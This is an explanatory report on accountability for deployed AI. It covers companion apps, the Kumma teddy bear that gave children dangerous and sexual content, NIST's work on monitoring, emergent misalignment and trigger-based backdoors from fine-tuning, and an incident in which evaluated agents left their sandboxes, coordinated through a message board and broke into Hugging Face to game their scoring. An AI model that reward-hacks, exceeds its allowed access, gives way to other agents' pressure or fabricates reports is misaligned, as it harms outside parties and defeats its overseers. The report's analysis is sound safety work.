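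These results concern a few extra messages at the end of a chat. They don't show that anyone became dependent or came to harm, and an experiment on people new to an app is weak evidence about someone who has used it every night for a year. But the covert political experiment is little reason to feel reassured about companion apps. Its chatbot rarely had a chance to influence users, whereas a companion app has one in every chat, with a person who may already be fond of it.

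None of the laboratories' frameworks fits manipulation well. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's protections for released models as guarding against misuse and misalignment. A companion app that pleads with people to stay may be doing exactly what its owner wants, so it is hard to call misaligned, and no outsider is misusing it. A critical capability level would not help much either, because making a lonely person feel guilty does not require superhuman skill.

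The product builder is best placed to catch manipulation. It writes the chatbot's instructions, chooses what to measure and stores the conversations, and it could test the chatbot's replies to a few hundred goodbyes in an afternoon before launch. It may also be the party that least wants to find a problem. Outsiders can do some of this testing, as De Freitas and colleagues did, because anyone with an account can say goodbye to a chatbot and read the reply. But they can't see its instructions or what happens to a user over several months.

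A model developer that sells access to other firms can't know which customer will write a manipulative instruction. Before release, though, it can write one itself, such as telling the model to make users feel guilty for leaving, and see whether the model obeys. It can then train the model to refuse. Like Google DeepMind's test, this would measure propensity, but it would cover manipulation for ordinary commercial motives instead of manipulation in an election. It would not catch manipulation that an app learned from its own users' ratings after the customer had received the model.

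## An AI toy built on another firm's model

Kumma is a $99 teddy bear that talks through a speaker inside it. In November 2025 a US consumer group reported that the bear had told its researchers where to find knives and had explained sexual fetishes at length. FoloToy, a company in Singapore, sells the bear, but the bear's answers came from GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind the ChatGPT update that flattered users. OpenAI had both the users' conversations and the model's weights in that earlier case. With Kumma, FoloToy made the product, OpenAI made the model, and the researchers who exposed the fault worked for neither company.

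### What PIRG found

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, part of the Public Interest Research Group, has reported on dangerous toys for 40 years. For its latest report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys. One, a small plastic robot, couldn't stay online long enough for a full test. The others were Kumma; Grok, a stuffed rocket made by Curio and unrelated to xAI's model; and Miko 3, a robot on wheels with a screen for a face. The researchers asked the toys about dangerous objects, sex, drugs and violence. They also checked privacy, parental controls and what each toy did to keep a child talking.

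In its default setting, Kumma said where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising the user to ask an adult. FoloToy lets owners change the bear's model on a web page. When running Mistral Large instead of the default model, the bear also gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match.

That detail soon got lost. The OECD's public incident database entry, *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025), attributes the match instructions to GPT-4o and describes children receiving them, although PIRG's testers were adults. The summary is labelled "AI generated". An engineer who started from it would look for the fault in the wrong firm's model.

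Kumma became much less guarded in longer conversations. Early on, all three toys tended to dodge questions about sex and drugs. When the researchers asked Kumma what cocaine was, it called cocaine a harmful drug and suggested talking about something fun. The researchers then kept conversations going for between ten minutes and an hour. Grok mostly kept to its limits, and Miko 3 forgot most of what they had said from one question to the next, so earlier talk could not build up and affect its answers. But after some harmless talk with Kumma about Peppa Pig and going on dates, a researcher mentioned "kink", and the bear explained the term, listed examples and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In longer conversations it introduced new sexual themes itself.

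Murray and colleagues admit that a child is unlikely to ask such questions in the same way, and the researcher was persistent in one of the worst exchanges. The toys also answer differently each time, so the transcripts don't show how often they fail. Still, a toymaker that tested the bear with a few short questions, each in a new conversation, could easily have missed the problem. OpenAI had publicly acknowledged this weakness in its safeguards three months before PIRG's report.

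At least three of the four toys seemed to rely partly on OpenAI's technology, and Curio names OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data. If Grok was using a similar model, Curio's own instructions and filters probably explain much of the difference between the rocket and the bear. Curio doesn't disclose which model it uses, so outsiders can't confirm this.

Miko 3 instead pressured users to stay, a fault that a filter for sex and violence would not catch. When one researcher asked to leave, the toy put on a scared expression and suggested another activity, much as companion apps pressure adults who say goodbye. It told another researcher that it would feel "very sad" if they went away.

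### What OpenAI's terms required of the toymaker

A developer that sells access to a model passes much of the responsibility for safety to the product builder through its usage policy. When PIRG asked OpenAI about toys, the company pointed to its policy, which requires firms that use its models to "keep minors safe" and not expose them to graphic self-harm, sexual or violent content. OpenAI added that it offers some tools for detecting harmful content and monitors activity on its services for violations. Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toymakers were required to use the tools or whether they used them.

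The policy states a result and leaves the method to the builder. This makes sense because FoloToy chose the bear's default model and decided who to sell the bear to. But a small toymaker could read "keep minors safe" without realising that it should test hour-long conversations. Nothing OpenAI told PIRG suggests that the toymaker had to send OpenAI the results of such tests.

OpenAI also told PIRG that nobody under 13 may use any of its models. Toymakers can still build on them, because the age limits apply to people using the developer's own chatbot, and firms that build on the model often face no similar restriction. PIRG called this a gap in the policies, according to cosmo-news-showbiz's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* (2026), a repost of an NBC News report. The child is a customer of FoloToy, which is a customer of OpenAI. US senators made a similar complaint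 in a March letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) and questioned why OpenAI had agreed to work with the toymaker Mattel.

Such a policy is hard for the developer to enforce. An explanation of a sexual practice may be acceptable in an app for adults and a serious violation in a teddy bear. The text that reaches the developer's servers could be identical in both cases, so the developer needs to know what the product is to recognise the violation.

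### Suspension, audit and return to sale

PIRG published its report on 13 November 2025. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later, according to aggregoctt's copy of an Ars Technica article, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that OpenAI cited its ban on using its services to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18".

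FoloToy stopped selling the bear and announced an audit. Its marketing director, Hugo Wu, said the audit would cover the model's alignment, content filters, data protection and safeguards for children (quoted in OODA Loop's *AI-Powered Stuffed Animal Pulled From Market After Disturbing Interactions With Children*). Sales resumed before the end of the month, after what FoloToy called "a full week of rigorous review" (quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back*).

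FoloToy said it had strengthened its content moderation and added safety rules through its cloud system. PIRG reported in December that Kumma no longer taught children about kinks or how to light matches. Landymore suspects that most of this improvement came from replacing GPT-4o with a newer model. Although a company can fix the answers described in a published report within a week, it can't study months of use in that time.

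It is still unclear which model the bear used after its return. Landymore found two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 among the options on FoloToy's web page, which suggests OpenAI had lifted the suspension. Neither company replied when asked. AFP, citing FoloToy's website, reported that Kumma now ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Both reports could be right, since owners can choose between models.

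### Who knew what

| Party | What it knew | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | How it had trained GPT-4o, and that safeguards can weaken in long conversations | Knowledge of how the finished toy behaved with a child |
| FoloToy | The bear's design, settings and customers | Knowledge of GPT-4o's training, and any way to change OpenAI's model |
| PIRG | How the bear answered a persistent adult | The logs, and any power to change the bear or the model |
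| Parents | Their own child | Reliable information about the model and how anyone had tested it |

OpenAI had some view of how the toy was used, because FoloToy's requests went to OpenAI's service, which OpenAI says it monitors for violations. The timing of the suspension suggests that this monitoring had not flagged the bear, or that nobody had acted on what it found.

FoloToy was in the best position to see the problem, because it could have talked to a finished bear for an hour. It could also have limited the harm without retraining the model, for example by giving the bear a shorter memory like Miko 3's. OpenAI's terms also made FoloToy responsible. But OpenAI let a toymaker use a model that it did not let children use directly, and it could have asked for test results first. Whether a court would hold a model's supplier liable for another company's product is a separate question.

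Parents had the least information. Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* describes an open letter criticizing firms for not adequately disclosing which models they use, how they test the toys or what guardrails they have. In a letter from the Office of Senator Blackburn, senators had already asked toymakers about their safeguards and given them until 6 January 2026 to answer.

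### Six kinds of monitoring

The same difficulty affects many products besides toys. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examines what makes AI systems hard to monitor once people are using them. The team started with 23 papers and drafted a set of categories. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and extended the reading to 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' comments by theme, and the team sorted extracts from the papers the same way.

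The result is a good guide to what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how often each difficulty occurs or how much harm it causes.

The six kinds of monitoring appear below with examples for a talking toy, which are not NIST's.

| Kind | What it measures | Example for a talking toy |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Do its answers still suit a child after a model update? |
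| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Does it stay online? |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | How long do children talk to it, and can they stop? |
| Security | Where attackers or misusers could get in | Can a stranger reach the microphone? |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and guidelines | Does the toymaker keep to the developer's usage policy? |
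| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects, including on human flourishing | How do children who grow up with it get on with other people? |

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, and Kumma's long conversations would fall under at least three of them. If a firm gave each category to a different team, each team could leave the bear to another.

On compliance, workshop participants reported that many organisations do not check for violations of their terms of service. Rao and colleagues also cite Klyman, who found little public information about how developers respond to violations. In the Kumma case, OpenAI likewise did not disclose the terms of the suspension or confirm when it ended.

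Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published research, which may mean that researchers have neglected the subject. One participant asked who is "actually using" a system and gave children as an example. Some of the most serious worries about AI toys concern human factors. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reports that Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, fears that the toys displace time with other people. A toymaker would not learn whether she is right by filtering out rude words.

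### Why information fails to flow back

A model developer usually learns how a customer's product behaves only if the customer checks and reports what it finds. Rao and colleagues cite Bommasani's research team on this point, and they describe the system for sharing information as immature. One workshop participant asked when firms should report "up vs down" the value chain, and nobody seems to have had a settled answer.

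Privacy is one obstacle to sharing logs. They may contain personal data that a firm cannot legally share without consent, and a developer may have promised its business customers to keep their data private. Pratt and Tanjaya, whom Rao and colleagues cite, note that such promises can block sharing even when the information would help. The promises are reasonable, since a hospital would be unlikely to buy access to a model if the developer's staff could read its patients' questions. A recording of a six-year-old talking to a teddy bear deserves at least as much protection.

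Summaries would avoid part of this problem, as they would for the study companion, but they hide detail. Rao and colleagues discuss this as a trade-off between privacy and granularity. A monthly count of the answers that FoloToy's filter blocked could show OpenAI that something had changed, but someone would still have to read a few of the conversations to find out why.

For commercial reasons, the developer may not want to reveal how it built the model, and the builder may not want to reveal its instructions to a supplier that could become a competitor. Disclosure can also bring legal trouble. Workshop participants complained that firms have little incentive to report incidents, and that some have good reason to withhold facts the public would want to know. A toymaker that finds a fault shortly before Christmas can report it and risk losing access to its model, or fix it quietly and leave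 every other toymaker using the same model to find the fault for itself.

Monitoring also costs money. Checking a large model's output takes computing power, and human reviewers cost even more. Participants pointed out that customers may not pay extra for monitoring, so a firm that does it thoroughly can lose business to one that doesn't. This could constrain a company selling a $99 bear, although talking to the bear for an hour now and then would cost the company very little.

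Even a firm willing to report a problem may not know where to send the report. Participants were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Public incident databases each have their own criteria, and incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Kumma appeared in the OECD's database after PIRG had made the toy famous. User feedback doesn't make up for these problems, because people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

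### Who monitors, and who acts

Rao and colleagues do not settle who should do the monitoring. Their participants also asked who could act on a discovery. That was the harder question for Kumma, because PIRG found the problem but could only publish its findings.

Participants worried that outside evaluations are often "one-off events". PIRG returned to Kumma in December, but a charity that buys a few toys a year can't follow every update to every model. Rao and colleagues therefore ask how to build lasting arrangements for outside testing. The EU AI Act specifies who must monitor a product, but only for high-risk systems.

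NIST returned to the subject in Internal Report 8621, on AI incidents, published in November 2026. The report draws on a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. It uses the agency's new term for AI, "super intelligence" or "SI", but it also covers ordinary failures, counting harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as incidents alongside cyberattacks. NIST plans to update its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and to explore new resources to help model developers prepare. Work on collecting evidence and sharing information is still to come, and a year after Kumma the duties of developers, deployers and users remain unsettled.

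### Whether usage policies and suspensions work

Developers can reply that they don't need to know everything about their customers' products, because they set rules and cut off firms that break them. The Kumma case partly supports this. OpenAI acted within a day of the report, and the bear went off sale and came back without its worst answers. A regulator would have found it hard to move as fast. Losing access to a model is a serious threat to a firm whose product can't talk without one, and OpenAI could cut off access because it ran the model on its own servers.

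But the rule was already in force when FoloToy put GPT-4o in a teddy bear, and it took a consumer group to trigger the sanction. Suspension also would not necessarily have silenced the bear, because FoloToy's web page shows that it could already run on a rival's model. Suspension might only have moved the conversations to that model, where OpenAI could no longer see them.

Four months after the Kumma report, PIRG tested how carefully AI developers check new customers. Futurism reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked PIRG's testers "no substantive vetting questions" and required little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors, a question that would have alerted the others to look more closely. PIRG built an imitation AI teddy bear on the platforms of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, each in under 15 minutes. These were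 only mock-ups, and a developer might still catch a real toy later.

A developer could ask that question at sign-up. If the customer answers yes, the developer could require a long-conversation test before launch and a named contact for faults. Dishonest customers would lie, but FoloToy was selling its teddy bear openly.

In November 2026 the BBC tested an AI plush toy for three-year-olds that answered a question about sex with a self-harm crisis reply, and nobody could find out who made the toy (Stan, 2026, *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds*). A usage policy is of little help when nobody can identify the customer it applies to.

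Retailers and lawmakers have begun to restrict sales of AI toys. California will pause sales of AI chatbot toys for under-16s from 1 January, according to *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards* (2026), a blog post on toynews-online.biz. Ulanoff (2026), in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*, reports that Amazon removed many AI toys in early December and announced safety checks like those it might normally reserve for fire extinguishers and life jackets. A retailer can refuse a toy without knowing which model it uses or getting the developer's help. But these checks happen before the sale, and a bear bought in November may have changed by February, as Pendley (2026) warns in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday*. To detect such changes, Amazon would have to keep some of the bears and continue testing how they respond in conversation.

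## Fine-tuning by a downstream firm

FoloToy could change its teddy bear's instructions and filters, but not the OpenAI model behind the bear's answers. Many other product builders change the model they use by fine-tuning it on their own examples, such as a law firm's past contracts or a software company's code. Fine-tuning alters the same weights that the developer's safety training shaped, so it can weaken the effects of that training or change the model in ways that neither firm intended.

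### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In February 2025, researchers reported that after they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call this emergent misalignment in the later version of the paper, published in *Nature* as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

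The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code. Every answer in the training set consisted only of code with a security flaw, and none mentioned the flaw. As the researchers expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. They then asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones.

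The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to a set of eight questions about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The fine-tuned model wrote that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, and suggested hiring a hitman to someone who was fed up with their husband. Because the researchers chose the questions, 20% is not an estimate of how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use. They also warn that their tests may not predict practical harm.

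Three comparison models help to explain the result.

- **Secure code.** The researchers trained this model in much the same way, but on code without the flaws.
- **Insecure code on request.** The answers contained the same flawed code, but the users had asked for it, for example to teach a class.
- **Jailbreak training.** This model learned to comply with harmful requests instead of refusing them.

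None of the three became misaligned in the same broad way. The second is the most informative because it changed only the apparent reason for the code. An assistant looks malicious if it hides flaws in a customer's code, but not if it supplies them to a teacher. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the assistant's apparent intent as well as from the code.

The jailbreak comparison matters more to a firm planning its tests because models trained on hidden flaws usually still refused openly harmful requests. A firm that checked only for refusals could wrongly conclude that the safety training was intact.

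### How much the effect varies

The rate was about 50% in GPT-4.1, the strongest model Betley and colleagues tested, and close to zero in weaker ones. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from Alibaba, it stayed below one answer in ten. Other researchers found the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and in most model families it increased with size. GPT-4.1 is now well behind the best models, so the trend is a good reason to test newer ones, though it can't show how they would behave.

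Misalignment also increased when the researchers asked for answers in the form of Python code, and it appeared in some models that had seemed unaffected. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on 14,927 number sequences written by a model instructed to be evil. The effect was strongest when the test questions resembled the training examples. They could also produce a model that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a certain word. A firm could therefore test a model with ordinary chat questions, find no problems, and still sell a product that misbehaves in another format.

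Fine-tuning on other kinds of data can have effects similar to those of insecure code. Betley and colleagues review work in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports led to misalignment rates of up to 40%. Another team used wrong answers about subjects including education, law and car maintenance.

A normal company is unlikely to assemble such data by accident. In one study, at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before emergent misalignment appeared, and most of the experiments used at least partly synthetic data. When researchers trained a model on real human mistakes, it became broadly misaligned but also tended to become incoherent, which a firm would probably notice. The risk is greater for a company that collects bad examples on purpose, for instance to build a model that tests the company's security.

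### When the training data are harmless

An older finding is probably more relevant to most firms. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) found that fine-tuning Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmless, commonly used training sets could weaken their safety training, though less than fine-tuning on harmful ones did.

A model with weakened safety training may comply with a dangerous request it would once have refused, but someone still has to make the request, whereas emergent misalignment can harm a user who asks an innocent question. A firm needs to test for both, and it can't rule out weakened safety training by inspecting its fine-tuning data for harmful content.

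Qi and colleagues also pointed out that existing safeguards restricted a model's behaviour in use but did not cover the risks of letting customers fine-tune it. A customer's fine-tuning may undo the original safety training, however good it is.

### Causes, detection and remedies

The leading explanation for emergent misalignment is that many kinds of bad behaviour share some of the same internal mechanisms, so training that strengthens these mechanisms for one behaviour also strengthens them for others. One team that Betley and colleagues cite used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into more interpretable features. The team found that training on insecure code strengthened a feature they called a "toxic persona", which then became active on questions unrelated to code.

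Safety training doesn't seem to be necessary for the effect. Betley and colleagues also found it in a base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or behave well. Developers therefore can't solve the problem just by changing the method of safety training.

Stopping fine-tuning early is not a simple remedy either. Betley and colleagues checked Qwen models every ten training steps and found that the models kept improving at the coding task as misalignment grew. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned overall.

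Their results on prediction are more encouraging. The model's internal activity recorded on a test question before fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This might eventually help a firm choose which questions to check most carefully. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports, in a review of recent work, that fine-tuning also leaves traces researchers can read by comparing a model's internal activity before and after.

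Researchers have tried several remedies:

- suppressing the internal activity linked to misalignment during fine-tuning, which can reduce the effect substantially
- adding a penalty to the training that steers it away from broad changes
- training the model afterwards on a small number of good examples, which helps even when they come from a different field

The last of these would be the easiest for a small firm to use, because it needs only more training data. The first requires access to the model's internals. All three take time and money, and a firm that thinks it has only taught a model to write better contracts has no obvious reason to spend either.

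### Safety tests for a model that no longer exists

Suppose firm B, which makes the study companion, fine-tunes firm A's model on old tutoring sessions. A tested the model before release and gave B the results, which were accurate but apply to weights that B no longer uses. If the fine-tuning introduced something that harms pupils, both firms can truthfully say that the model A sold to B had passed its tests.

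B may be unable to repeat A's tests. A may keep its test questions private so that nobody can train a model to pass them, and it may have used specialist testers that B can't afford. B also can't easily tell whether a bad answer is new without the original model's answers to the same questions.

NIST's generative AI profile advises firms to reassess a third party's model after fine-tuning it, but not every firm will know how. EU law requires the model's original provider to give the downstream firm documentation. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models says this includes the model's intended tasks, technical specifications, integration requirements and information about its training data. The FAQ's list doesn't include tests for the downstream firm to run after changing the model.

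B can still run useful tests without A's help. Asking a model eight questions many times and having another model score the answers takes few resources, and it was enough to reveal the problem in GPT-4o. B should add questions in the formats its product uses, requests that the model ought to refuse, and some long conversations with a pretend pupil. A could make this much easier by supplying a few hundred test questions with the original model's scores, and it would not have to reveal the rest of its tests.

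### The EU's one-third threshold

A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model could become the provider of a new general-purpose model under the EU AI Act. The Act doesn't specify when this happens, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) limit it to changes that significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

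A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. The example below uses a model the size of the Qwen coding model and a training set like the one for insecure code.

| | Fine-tuning | Original training |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 32 billion | 32 billion |
| Tokens | 3 million | 18 trillion |
| Operations | 5.8 × 10^17 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| One-third threshold | – | 1.2 × 10^24 |

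The threshold is about two million times the compute used for fine-tuning. This ratio depends on the number of tokens, not the model's size, because size appears in both calculations. A firm would need to train on 6 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. At 500 tokens per example, that is 12 billion examples instead of 6,000.

Only the parameter count comes from Betley and colleagues' experiments. The figure of 3 million tokens is based on an assumed 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, used once, and the 18 trillion figure is also an assumption. Neither has to be exact, because even if the examples were ten times as long and the original training half as large, the fine-tuning would still fall short of the threshold by a factor of 100,000.

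If a firm doesn't know how much compute the developer used and can't estimate it, the European Commission substitutes a fixed threshold of a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The fine-tuning in the example falls far below both.

#### Why the Commission set it so high

The Commission expects a modification of this size to change a model enough to justify new duties. The firm will probably have used a lot of new data, which matters for copyright and for the public summary of training content. The Commission also thinks that the original developer of a model with systemic risk could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large change would affect that risk.

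The European Commission made the threshold relative to treat large and small models equally. Training on the same examples takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed limit would catch modifications of large models first. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may reach the threshold at present, and calls it "primarily forward-looking". In its FAQ, it adds that a high threshold lets most firms build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden".

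These are sensible reasons for not treating every customer of a fine-tuning service as another OpenAI. But emergent misalignment depends on what the examples taught the model, and compute measures only how much training a firm did. In the comparison between hidden flaws and flaws supplied on request, both models were trained on the same insecure code, but only the one trained on hidden flaws became broadly misaligned.

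A lower threshold would not necessarily help much. If the original model poses no systemic risk, a modifier that becomes a provider mainly has to document its changes and new data, and follow a copyright policy. The Commission limits these duties to the modification. Modifiers of models with systemic risk have heavier duties, but these focus on dangers to society as a whole. A short duty to retest any fine-tuned model before selling it would address the problem more directly, and would cost a small firm less than full provider documentation.

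The one-third criterion seems to remain in force, because the Commission's FAQ still included it in April 2026, nine months after the guidelines came out. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's bulletin from July, gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines on general-purpose models, but the Commission's document is dated 18 July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission can amend or withdraw them.

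### Rules that still reach the modifier

A firm below the threshold may still be the provider of an AI system if it builds the fine-tuned model into a product and sells it. The bans on manipulation and the disclosure rule for chatbots then apply. If the product is high-risk, the high-risk duties will also apply once they take effect. Under Article 25, a firm can also take on the high-risk duties by substantially modifying someone else's system.

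The class depends on the product's purpose, so a fine-tuned model will need testing before sale if it ranks job applicants but not if it is used in a general writing assistant, even when fine-tuning changed its behaviour more than anyone noticed. Japan's voluntary guidelines, which assign developers' duties to firms that fine-tune models, have no compute threshold.

The European Commission also says its guidelines cover only the AI Act, not other EU laws, including those on liability. Staying below the threshold therefore doesn't protect a firm from a claim by someone its product has injured.

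### Hosted fine-tuning and open weights

How much the model developer can do depends on where the fine-tuning happens. In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples, and the developer trains and runs the model on its own servers. With open weights, the customer downloads the model and can train it anywhere.

| | Hosted fine-tuning | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Developer can screen them | Developer need never see them |
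| Tests of the changed model | Developer can repeat its original tests | Builder has to arrange them |
| Internal activity | Developer can inspect it | Builder can inspect it |
| Answers in use | Developer can filter them | Only the builder can filter them |
| Withdrawal | Developer can switch the model off | Developer can't recall the builder's copy |

Screening the examples is the obvious first safeguard, but a list of numbers or a piece of flawed code contains none of the threats or insults that a filter might look for. Betley and colleagues warn that the training data may not include the harmful behaviour a developer hopes to catch. OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4o's weights, so they had to fine-tune it through OpenAI's service. The service accepted their insecure code, though the experiments don't show what screening it applied.

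Testing the fine-tuned model is more reliable than reading the training examples, because it can reveal effects that nobody expected from the data. A developer that hosts the fine-tuning can compare the new model with the old one and hold it back if it has become much worse. The developer still needs to know how the customer will use the model, since misalignment may appear only in certain formats.

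With open weights, a capable builder or an outside researcher can inspect the model's internals and try the remedies that depend on them, without asking the developer's permission. Betley and colleagues used open Qwen models to track misalignment during training for this reason. But a small company that downloads a model to save money may have nobody who knows how to do this.

The distinction could also affect who is legally responsible. The European Commission says in a footnote that who modified a model must be assessed case by case, and that control of the weights may be an important factor when a customer fine-tunes through a developer's service. If the developer counts as the modifier, the changed version would seem to remain part of the original model's lifecycle. The developer would then have to keep its documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, continue assessing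 that risk.

That argument is much harder to make when a builder has downloaded the weights and trained them on its own computers. The developer may not know the new version exists. The AI Act gives the builder no specific duty to repeat the safety tests unless it passes the compute threshold or sells a high-risk product, even though it may be the only firm able to run them.

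## Agents that caused harm during testing

Firms test AI models before release to find dangers before the public is exposed to them. In July 2026, two such tests affected people outside the companies running them. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Days later, a Claude model that Anthropic was running on live websites sent an invented tip about a murder to a Philadelphia police site. No customer had built, bought or changed anything in either case, so each company was responsible for its own test.

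### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluation measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. It ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without direct internet access, and meant each agent to work alone. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the damage, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

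Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the attack on Hugging Face for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, reached limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

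The agents' motive was to get a passing score. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among these 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks, but their written reasoning shows that they thought the scoring program would also check their method. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about that program. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis on the agents' search for ready-made solutions.

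According to both accounts, the attack was pointless even as a way to cheat. OpenAI's version of the test did not check the agents' method, so the answers they already had would have passed.

### Seven weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the attack.

| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
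| 27 June | A security alert led staff to ExploitGym agents and their message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal service, which then failed | Staff took it offline and fixed known weaknesses; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert led staff to agents inside OpenAI's research systems | Staff stopped the evaluation and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

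Hugging Face ended the attack on 13 July by cutting off the agents, before OpenAI, which was running them, knew about it. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

OpenAI now says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The failure to respond sooner to the alert of 27 June is the hardest to excuse. In May, the people who saw the problem may not have understood it, but in June the staff on call had already traced the activity to the agents.

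Most of this timeline comes from OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates for the outside investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the agreed scope excluded the safeguards, OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues state that the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They add that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of their judgments in drafting. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it doesn't explain why the evaluation was still running after 27 June.

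### Why the release safeguards were off

OpenAI's products add safeguards to the model, including instructions to stay within bounds, filters that block dangerous hacking requests, and an optional second model that reviews risky actions. None of these safeguards protected the ExploitGym runs. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure.

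Testers have a good reason to switch off safeguards that change what a model does. If a filter blocks every hacking attempt, for example, they learn little about how well the model can hack. That reason doesn't extend to monitors that read the agents' reasoning and alert staff, because these leave the measurement largely intact. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations.

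OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident. Still, even the older monitor might have caught something.

The problem began before testing. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) distinguishes the stage at which a failure becomes visible from the stage that made it possible. At OpenAI, training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for probing the systems around them, and both habits grew more common during training. An inspection at the start of the evaluation would have come after these habits had developed. The paper's proposed lifecycle for agents has four stages (creation, deployment, operation and maintenance) and no separate one for testing, so a team that planned its safeguards by that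 list could easily overlook an evaluation like ExploitGym.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of reasoning in all training and evaluation where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default from June, when staff needed a reason to stop the run. Pausing is a better default when the people on call don't yet understand what they are seeing.

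### Cheating that spreads between agents

One agent in the Hugging Face attack wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. A test of the first agent alone might have recorded a refusal.

Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% of them quickly joined in. Many had noted that the attack was outside their task. A few declined, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

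Much of the agents' discussion on the board was about ways to cheat. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents ran experiments for the group at the risk of failing their own task, sometimes under pressure from other agents. Together the agents reached milestones that none of them could have reached alone.

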